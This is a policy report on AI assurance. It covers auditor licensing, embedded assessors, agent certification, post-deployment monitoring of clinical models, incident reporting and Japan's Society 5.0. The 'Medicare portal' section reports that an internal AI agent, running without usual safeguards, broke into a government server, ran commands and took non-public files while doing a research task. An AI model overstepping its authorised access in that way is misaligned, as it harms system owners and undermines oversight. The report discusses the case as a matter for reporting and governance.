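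Auditors list their qualifications and methods in the registry, but unlike a doctor's licence, registration under the act requires no examination and does not imply the state's endorsement. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the bill.

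SB 813 comes closer to licensing auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organizations, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements.

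While debating the bill, legislators considerably reduced the legal protection a company gains from being audited. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and also to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a judge or jury can consider the audit's quality.

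Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and that the two laws are a small step towards one. OpenAI also called the laws a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer federal requirements.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, requires the commission to evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for independent verification organisations. The commission could conclude that the state should not have one, although the Transparency Coalition describes the bill as an instruction to recommend legislation for licensing auditors. The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for the work.

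### The White House accord and embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. As Desai describes it, the companies are to watch for risks, set up controls and have outsiders check that those controls work. An independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the company's response. But the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore comply by giving a team months of access or by hiring a former supplier for a week.

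Two developers have announced terms for independent assessors. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

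These arrangements solve part of the access problem. An assessor who works inside the company for months can hear about a failed safeguard in conversation with staff, whereas a yearly auditor sees only what is in the files. The right to publish without a veto also prevents the company from suppressing a bad report. However, a delay can matter nearly as much as a veto if customers decide whether to use a new model before the report is published.

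Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but the examiners have more authority. A bank cannot remove its examiners, and they can start proceedings against it, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has no legal duty to let it stay. Working inside a company also does not guarantee independence. In 2009 David Beim reviewed how the New York Federal Reserve had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential to them.

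Embedded work also isn't necessarily an audit. Without criteria agreed in advance, assessors can report what they found but not whether the company passed. That suits a field where nobody can yet list all the ways a model might fail, but it will frustrate readers who want to compare developers.

### Accountants and AI agents

Most companies that buy AI want a report on the agent they are about to use, and will never have an assessor inside a frontier developer. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for AI agents. The partners claim that it is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

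The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 is a certification for agents, and its assessors repeat its technical tests every quarter. For the travel company's booking agent, the SOC 2 examination might check who can change the list of approved sellers, while the AIUC-1 tests might check whether a hotel's web page can make the agent pay somebody else.

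Repeating the tests every quarter is better than a yearly audit for a product whose model changes several times a year, but the agent could still change the day after a test. A customer should also ask whether the tests adapt to the agent's defences, since fixed attacks missed most of the weaknesses in the published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. An insurer that pays for the failures has good reason to want strict tests, but less if it earns more from selling certificates than it risks on claims.

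### Britain's plan for a market in assurance

In September 2025, the British government decided to support the people who assess AI systems before certifying their work. In its roadmap, it counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors were a relatively small part of this market. The government thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fell.

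The roadmap identifies four problems. Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an assessment, and no accredited organisation had issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Assessors struggle to find staff who understand machine learning as well as law and standards. Companies withhold the information that assessors need, sometimes for fear of exposing secrets. There is also little joint research on how to assess the most capable models.

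The government considered three remedies for poor-quality assessments: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It preferred the first because technical standards were not mature enough for the other two, and certifying a process too early could suggest agreement on methods where none exists. It planned a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, a guide to the information assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods, due to open for applications in spring 2026.

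Training people first makes sense because a registry and random assignment are of little use without competent auditors, but it does little about the other causes of bad audits. The Gujarat auditors' readings became more accurate when their incentives changed, so their earlier false readings were not a sign that they couldn't use their instruments. The plan also relies on guidelines and possible later measures to obtain information, so for now a company can refuse an assessor's request.

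The government that wrote the roadmap has left office, and the official website now labels the document as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label does not mean that the plan has been withdrawn or that the new government has adopted it. An assessor considering hiring staff based on the roadmap should wait for the new government to confirm the roadmap's spending.

### Can auditors whom developers pay protect the public?

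The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, argues for private AI auditors by comparing them with accountants. Large accounting firms stake their reputations on a company's figures, and a single fraud can destroy a firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after the energy company Enron collapsed. An AI auditor with inside access could likewise verify what the public cannot see, and the risk to its reputation would keep it honest.

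Enron is weaker support for this argument than it seems, because Andersen had just as much reputation to lose when it approved Enron's accounts. An AI auditor may also depend more on each client than an accounting firm does. If all clients are the same size, an accounting firm with 500 clients loses 0.2% of its income when one leaves, while a specialist with five frontier developers as clients loses 20%. An assessor can come to serve the interests of those it assesses, which economists call capture, even without bribery. For example, staff may stop asking awkward questions because they expect to work with the same engineers next year.

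Licensing helps if somebody inspects the auditors afterwards. After Enron, the United States created a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the figure overstates the general rate, but it shows that even an old, licensed profession needs checking. California's registry has no comparable programme of routine inspections.

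Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. Suppose an auditor would earn €1 million in future fees by approving a bad system, with a 5% chance that a court would later hold the auditor liable. Damages would have to exceed €20 million to make approval unprofitable. A small firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so liability deters auditors only if they have insurance or large assets. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also narrow the scope of their work, which makes their reports less useful.

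Assigning auditors to developers addresses capture more directly than the other responses and has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from audits of industrial pollution. Developers can still pay for the audits through a common fund. Illinois could keep most of its law and change only who selects the auditor, perhaps from a short list of firms that the developer may challenge for a conflict of interest.

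Governments can also employ evaluators themselves, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Public evaluators do not rely on developers for future contracts. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff, and ministers who want investment or a national champion can put pressure on them. They seem most useful for the few frontier models whose developers would provide most of any private assessor's income.

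None of these remedies helps if the audit's scope is too narrow. An honest, competent auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules will give a favourable report to a company that follows careless rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Such a report can give false reassurance, and if buyers stop running their own tests because of it, the public may be worse off than with no report. To prevent this, somebody other than the developer should set the criteria, and the auditors should state on the first page of the report what they did not examine.

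Wider audits cost more, which matters most to small firms. A €200,000 audit takes 0.04% of revenue from a company earning €500 million, but 10% from one earning €2 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers from the audit duty, which is reasonable for risks that only the largest models pose. But when a note-taking tool makes a mistake about an allergy, the danger to the patient is the same whether the supplier is small or large. For such products, a trade association or a group of hospitals could pay for one thorough audit and share the report, as long as each hospital checks that it uses the audited version.

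## Assurance after deployment

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it. Even if a hospital keeps using the audited version of a tool, the findings can stop being true as the hospital's patients, staff and other software change. Somebody has to keep collecting evidence while the system is in use and act when the evidence contradicts the findings.

### Why a true claim can become false

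A deployed system may become less accurate because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested it and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital may install a system that raises an alarm when it predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system's inputs may change if the hospital opens a cancer ward whose patients have unusual blood counts. The meaning of an input can also change. If surgeons start giving every patient antibiotics as a precaution, an antibiotic order no longer suggests that a doctor suspects an infection, and a system that relies on such orders will raise more false alarms.

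People may also change how they use the system. Nurses who trust the alarm may start checking patients less often when it is silent, although nobody tested whether that is safe. The supplier may update the model. The surroundings can change too. If the hospital dismisses the night team that answered the alarms, patients wait longer for treatment even though the predictions are as accurate as before.

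These changes often cause no visible fault. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can decline while memory use and other routine measures stay normal.

### A constant accuracy with mostly false alarms

Suppose the sepsis alarm detects 90% of patients with sepsis and stays silent for 90% of the others. The hospital tests it in intensive care, where 20% of patients develop sepsis, and then installs it on all wards, where 2% do.

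| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | All wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Patients classified correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |

The hospital could truthfully report that the alarm's accuracy is still 90%. But only one in six alarms now turns out to be sepsis, down from two in three, so nurses may start ignoring them. A claim about an alarm should therefore state how common the condition is, or give the share of alarms that are true and say where that share was measured.

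### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

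The sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors already noticed. When it raised an alarm, the patient had sepsis 12% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

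Given one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. This is a failure of validation more than a case of distribution shift, because Epic's reported accuracy probably never measured what hospitals needed. Hospitals could have found the problem earlier by testing the model on their own patients.

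Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

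| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case higher | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, but Michigan would have caught far fewer sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. The test also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one. All four sites had retrained the model first, so the results do not show how it performs without retraining. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

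The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of the patients whom the second version flagged had sepsis. But the model calculates a new score every few minutes, and counting each score separately gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who hears every alert would experience a rate of false alerts closer to the second figure.

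In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model. Publishing a bad result evidently does not ensure that hospitals stop using a product.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device law has traditionally required manufacturers to ask for a new authorisation before making a significant change. This protects patients from untested updates but also delays improvements. A 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise certain future changes together with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), retains the three parts of the December 2024 version: a list of changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. The FDA described the process in detail in 2024:

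1. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, and says whether people or software will make them and whether every customer will get the same version.
2. For each change, it describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
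4. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the device.
5. Before each update, the manufacturer runs the agreed tests and compares the new version with both the original and the latest one. If the update fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the update.
6. If the update passes, the manufacturer releases it, tells users what changed, and monitors the device in use.

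The FDA's invented examples show where such a plan ends.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting about as many emergencies | Claiming that the alarm now predicts emergencies before they begin |
| Skin-lesion software | Using more phones with good enough cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering the software to patients |
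| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a group of patients with little earlier data | The same retraining, but with a different way of determining the correct answers |
| Feeding-tube checker | Detecting more misplaced tubes on X-rays | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

A change outside the plan usually needs a new application, even if it is an improvement. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

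Comparing each update with the original version is an important safeguard against small losses that add up. Suppose the intensive-care alarm detects 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and detection would fall to 82.5%. If it compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be three points.

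A plan for updates works well when a manufacturer controls its model and can describe the next changes. It works less well for products built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer may not know what the supplier will change. The plan also does not stop an unchanged device from becoming less accurate when its patients change, so monitoring matters even without updates.

### How much monitoring happens

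In 2025, more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices had FDA authorisation, according to slides published by the National Academies. That year, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of such devices in real use.

Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 of these devices in 2025 and found that 60 had been involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which occurred within a year of authorisation. A recall may require only a software correction, as it did for Waymo's cars. The low share of recalled devices is weak evidence of safety, because a manufacturer recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in the same year that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and only 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients.

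The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI to help hospitals monitor programs that read medical images. According to Nirujan and colleagues, a language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report after details that identify the patient are removed. The registry then compares this diagnosis with the program's answer. When the two disagree or performance declines, hospital staff can review the cases and report what they find.

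A registry that pools data from many hospitals can help locate a problem. If a program gets worse at only one hospital, a new scanner there may be the cause, whereas a decline at every hospital suggests a faulty update. But the diagnoses extracted from radiologists' reports can be wrong, and a radiologist who saw the program's answer before writing the report may have repeated its mistake.

### Monitoring without correct answers

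A hospital may wait years to learn whether a scan missed a cancer. For other predictions, it never learns the correct answer because staff acted on the prediction. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 200 early and prevent 40 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 60 of the flagged patients, so the share of correct alarms appears to be 30% instead of 50%. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, the model may learn to rate patients like those 40 as low risk.

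Withholding treatment from some flagged patients would show whether the flags were correct, but it would usually be unethical. Hospitals can instead monitor the model's inputs, which are available immediately. One common measure of change in an input is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the test patients were under 50 and 55% of current patients are, the gap at that age is 25 percentage points.

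Such a gap shows that the patients have changed, but not that the predictions have become worse. In one of the reviewed studies, Lewis and colleagues therefore simulate shifts before release to find which measures give a useful warning for a particular model. Without this step, a monitoring system may send many alerts that need no action, until staff ignore them or turn them off. An alert is more useful if it also identifies the likely cause, because a laboratory's switch to different units needs a different response from a flu epidemic.

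The most direct method is for experts to check a random sample of the system's outputs. This costs more than an automated comparison, but it measures errors and does not depend on outcomes that treatment has changed.

### Staged updates and rollback

A hospital can first run a new version silently, recording its answers without showing them to staff. After the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues switched to the second sepsis model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, which allowed a direct comparison. They could not run both models silently because staff depended on the alarms. The hospital can then give the new version to a few randomly chosen wards while the others keep the old one. If errors rise only on those wards, a seasonal change in patients is an unlikely explanation.

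Before the release, the hospital should decide what result will make it return to the previous version. Suppose its note-taking tool normally records a wrong dose in one note in 1,000, and doctors check 200 random notes a week. If the hospital rolls back whenever they find two or more wrong doses in a week, it will make a needless rollback about once every 57 weeks. If an update raises the error rate to one in 100, the hospital has about a 60% chance of catching it in the first week and an 84% chance within two. A hospital that writes 5,000 notes a week would record about 50 wrong doses each week until it rolled back. Rolling back after a single wrong dose would raise the chance of catching the bad update in the first week to 87%, but would cause a needless rollback about every six weeks.

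Rollback works only if the supplier has kept the old version and somebody on duty has the authority to order it. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a rollback plan. Rollback cannot fix problems caused by distribution shift, because the old version would be used on the same changed patient population, and it may bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed. In those cases it is safer to switch the tool off and have staff do the work, if they still can.

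### Keeping the safety case up to date

The shuttle's safety case allows for somebody stepping out in front of it on one trip in 1,000. Suppose the operator keeps count and finds that this now happens on one trip in 400, perhaps because a new café has opened beside the route. The calculated probability of hitting a pedestrian is then one in eight million per trip, above the limit of one in ten million. The operator could make the shuttle slow down near the café until a new analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

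Some researchers want to make this routine. Railway and aviation studies reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues link live monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions triggers a new safety evaluation, an approach called "continuous recertification". Other studies propose automated gates that block an update if required evidence is missing or a test result is too low. Such a gate can stop a developer from forgetting a test, but it cannot determine whether the test was suitable. A safety case that software updates automatically has the same limitation. For example, the new café might also hide pedestrians from view, and a count of people stepping out would not reveal this.

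Little evidence exists so far on how well these methods work over time. Many of the reviewed studies describe designs or prototypes, and few follow them through long use. Practice also lags behind research. One of these studies, covering 53,925 open-source software projects, found that developers adopted tools for tracking experiments much more often than tools for detecting drift. Another found that 85 projects using software for fairness, privacy or explanation rarely logged how well the model worked for different groups of people. Without such logs, a team could not later show that its safety claim still held for wheelchair users, for example.

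### Who has to report an incident?

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Laws usually require reports of only some incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
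| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Mainly loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

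Of these, the device rules cover near misses best, because a dangerous malfunction counts even if nobody was hurt. The European rule will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

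### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. On 19 June it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

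| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
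| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

The government revealed the breach to the public later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

None of the three rules in the comparison above would clearly have required a report. The agent was neither a medical device nor a high-risk product on the European market, and nobody was killed or injured. The separate European duty for general-purpose models might apply to some break-ins, but it is unclear whether it covers an internal agent that enters an Australian server. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though its government wants to introduce one in 2027. A rule that requires reports only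 after serious harm will not cover an event like this, even though an agent that breaks into one server to complete a harmless task could do the same to a more sensitive one.

A 15-day reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Counted from 12 August, it would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days. Shortening that period would have required a duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice a break-in. The government also took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the people responsible for national security and AI safety. A single contact point with staff on duty would have helped.

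A developer may reasonably want time to separate real break-ins from harmless events among billions of runs, which is a good reason to allow a short, incomplete first report followed by a full one. The developer has less reason to stay silent once it has identified the server, because the owner can't repair a vulnerability it doesn't know about.

### Under-reporting, and what aviation does differently

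Even when the law requires reports, many incidents go unreported. Staff may not notice them, may not know they have to report them, or may fear blame. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients.

The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety because some developers report a larger share of their incidents than others. If one developer has 50 incidents and reports 40, while another has 100 and reports 5, the second looks eight times safer but has had twice as many incidents. A public ranking based on these reports would punish the more honest developer.

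A 1974 crash taught the American aviation industry the value of sharing information about near misses. In December of that year, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and chart. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

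Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and sends warnings to the whole industry. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents separately to an independent investigator.

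A similar system for AI could let an engineer report an agent's attempted break-in before anyone was harmed, and let other developers check whether their agents behave the same way. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. There are thousands of airline pilots, but only a few companies have the most capable models, so a description of the incident might identify the company or even the team. Lawmakers would also have to decide whom a waiver should protect. Aviation's waiver mainly encourages individuals to admit their mistakes. If a similar waiver covered AI companies, a company could escape the consequences of careless monitoring by reporting each break-in afterwards.

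## Japan's Society 5.0 and its approach to assurance

Most assurance methods assume that somebody is responsible for the whole system and can stop it, but for ten years Japan's government has been planning a society in which AI links systems with many different owners. It also sees public anxiety about AI as an obstacle to that plan, so it wants the systems to be safe and the public to feel confident about them.

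### What Society 5.0 means

The government introduced the term "Society 5.0" in January 2016 in its Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which set research policy for five years. The 5.0 marks it as the successor to hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies. In an information society, people look up data and decide what to do. In Society 5.0, sensors collect data from streets, machines and human bodies, AI analyses the data, and systems use the results to affect the physical world by advising a person or moving a machine. The Sixth Basic Plan, adopted in March 2021, put more weight on people's lives, describing a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and lets each of them pursue their own kind of well-being.

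The government hopes Society 5.0 will help with ageing, labour shortages and the decline of rural regions. About 29% of Japan's population is 65 or older, and many areas cannot find enough bus drivers or care workers. In areas without drivers, driverless buses could take elderly residents to the clinic.

The town of Eiheiji opened Japan's first passenger service of this kind in May 2023. Its small electric carts travel at up to 12 km/h along a former railway line, and one remote supervisor oversees three of them. The research institute AIST developed the system with Yamaha Motor, Mitsubishi Electric and Soliton Systems, and a local company runs the service. In October 2023 a cart touched the pedal of a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for more than four months. Investigators found that the developers had trained the recognition software on too few pictures of unattended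 bicycles seen from behind.

### Many owners, one hazard

The self-driving carts in the town of Eiheiji run on a single path. Society 5.0 would connect such carts to other services, and the combined system can fail even when every part meets its specification.

A hypothetical town gives elderly residents wristbands that detect falls. To save battery power, the wristband sends its data every three minutes. A software company's AI then waits five minutes to see whether the person gets up. The town's dispatch program collects requests for another five minutes before it sends a nurse in a driverless cart. The nurse may therefore leave 13 minutes after the fall, although the town's doctors want a limit of ten. Each supplier can prove that its product works as specified, but nobody has checked the total delay.

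The software company could cut its waiting time to one minute, bringing the total down to nine. But if false alarms then rise from 10 to 40 a day and the town has enough nurses for only 20, some residents will wait much longer than before, and the service will be worse overall.

The town therefore needs a safety case for the whole service, an organisation responsible for it, and contracts that require suppliers to announce changes. Without such contracts, the responsible organisation may learn of a change only from the complaints.

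### *Anzen* and *anshin*

Translators often render *anzen* (safety) and *anshin* (peace of mind) together as "safety and security", which is misleading because *anshin* does not refer to protection from attackers. In 2004, an expert panel of Japan's science ministry described *anzen* as something people can judge objectively, by whether a thing harms people, organisations or property, and *anshin* as a matter of personal judgement. People have *anshin* when they believe that events will not differ much from what they expect, and that they could accept whatever does happen.

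A place can be safe without giving people peace of mind. In 2016 Tokyo's governor postponed moving the city's fish market to Toyosu, a former gasworks site. Later tests found up to 100 times the permitted level of benzene in the groundwater. Experts advised that the market was safe to use because nobody would drink the water, but many traders and customers remained worried. The market opened in October 2018, after the city did more work on the site.

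Japan's response to mad cow disease suggests that a certificate can give people *anshin* (peace of mind) without *anzen* (safety). From October 2001, the authorities tested every slaughtered cow, although the test could rarely detect the disease in young animals. In 2005 the government's food safety experts concluded that exempting cattle aged 20 months or less would barely change the risk, and the government stopped requiring tests for them. Local authorities kept testing all cattle until 2013 because consumers found it reassuring. Testing young cattle added almost nothing to safety, but it did little harm beyond its cost because other measures, such as removing the riskiest parts of each animal, protected consumers.

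Reassurance does more harm when it replaces protection. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, its operator, Tepco, admitted that it had hesitated to add measures against severe accidents partly because it feared alarming local residents. If the public believes a plant is perfectly safe, any safety improvement looks like an admission that it wasn't. A supplier that has promised its care robots are perfectly safe would have the same reason to delay a recall.

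Certificates can therefore give people peace of mind even when a system is unsafe, but only until an accident happens. They are a better basis for confidence if they list what the system cannot do. The 2004 definition also implies that evidence about accident rates is not enough, because people want to know who will help them if something goes wrong. A compensation fund could give an anxious passenger more *anshin* than a slightly lower failure rate, although it would not make the cart safer.

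### The argument for agile governance

Japan's economy ministry, METI, proposed "agile governance" for Society 5.0 in a series of reports that began in 2020. Governments, companies and citizens analyse risks, set goals, design a system to meet them, operate it and evaluate the results. If the system misses a goal, its operators change the system. They also check regularly whether the goals still make sense. The argument for this approach runs as follows:

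1. AI changes faster than legislators can revise detailed rules.
2. Companies know more than officials about how their systems work and fail.
3. Officials should therefore set goals, while companies choose the methods, explain them and correct them.
4. Companies will do this honestly, because customers, investors and authorities will notice and react if they do not.

The claim about speed has good support, since Japan replaced its first AI Basic Plan after less than seven months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they drafted the revision. But some duties, such as keeping logs and reporting accidents, hardly depend on the technology, so speed is a poor reason to leave them out of the law.

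Companies know more than regulators about their systems, which also makes it easier for them to hide problems. Setting goals helps only if somebody makes them measurable. A small cart operator told to "transport residents safely" has to guess what that requires, whereas a detailed rule would at least specify what to buy.

The claim that companies will act honestly is the most doubtful. The polluting factories in Gujarat had customers, a regulator and a legal limit, but their auditors' reports were still false. Some companies in Japan also did not cooperate with government inquiries under the country's AI law, according to a Japanese news site's summary of the government's November outline for changing the law (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *AI法見直しの骨子案*, 2026). The outline does not name the companies.

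Supporters can reply that goal-based rules can still be strongly enforced. In an opinion titled *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, members of the government's regulatory reform council (Ochiai, Nakamuro et al., 2026) call for rules about performance instead of detailed specifications, along with stronger enforcement and new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them. Japan's medical device law already combines flexibility with control. Since 2020, it has allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future changes approved in advance, much as in the United States.

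### Who is accountable when rules keep changing?

If officials revise guidelines every few months, the people affected need a real chance to object each time. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in June 2026 that the consultation on the second AI Basic Plan lasted less than a week. It asked for about a month and noted that an earlier consultation on the government's AI guidelines had been similarly short. An association of care-home residents, without the policy staff that a business group can have, probably could not reply within a week.

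Secrecy makes the problem worse. A separate expert group has been reviewing the list of risks in the government's guidelines for AI businesses. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG* (2026), the group met three times between August and October, and each time the secretariat withheld its explanatory papers. There may be good reasons to withhold details of a weapons risk, but it is hard to see why those reasons would apply to every paper about a general list of risks.

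Responsibility for individual accidents is also unsettled. On 24 November 2026 a government panel began discussing who is liable for contracts that AI agents make, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) (roughly, "Who is responsible if an AI places an order over budget?"). Until lawmakers settle this question, a traveller whose agent books a €4,000 flight instead of a €400 one cannot be sure who will bear the loss. The panel is also considering how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do. It plans to agree on a basic approach by the end of the year.

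### The AI law of May 2025

In December 2024, a government expert group set out the principle behind the law, that there should be legal rules only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). Parliament passed the law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. A Cabinet Office summary from November 2025 says Japan introduced the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many of its citizens were anxious about the technology.

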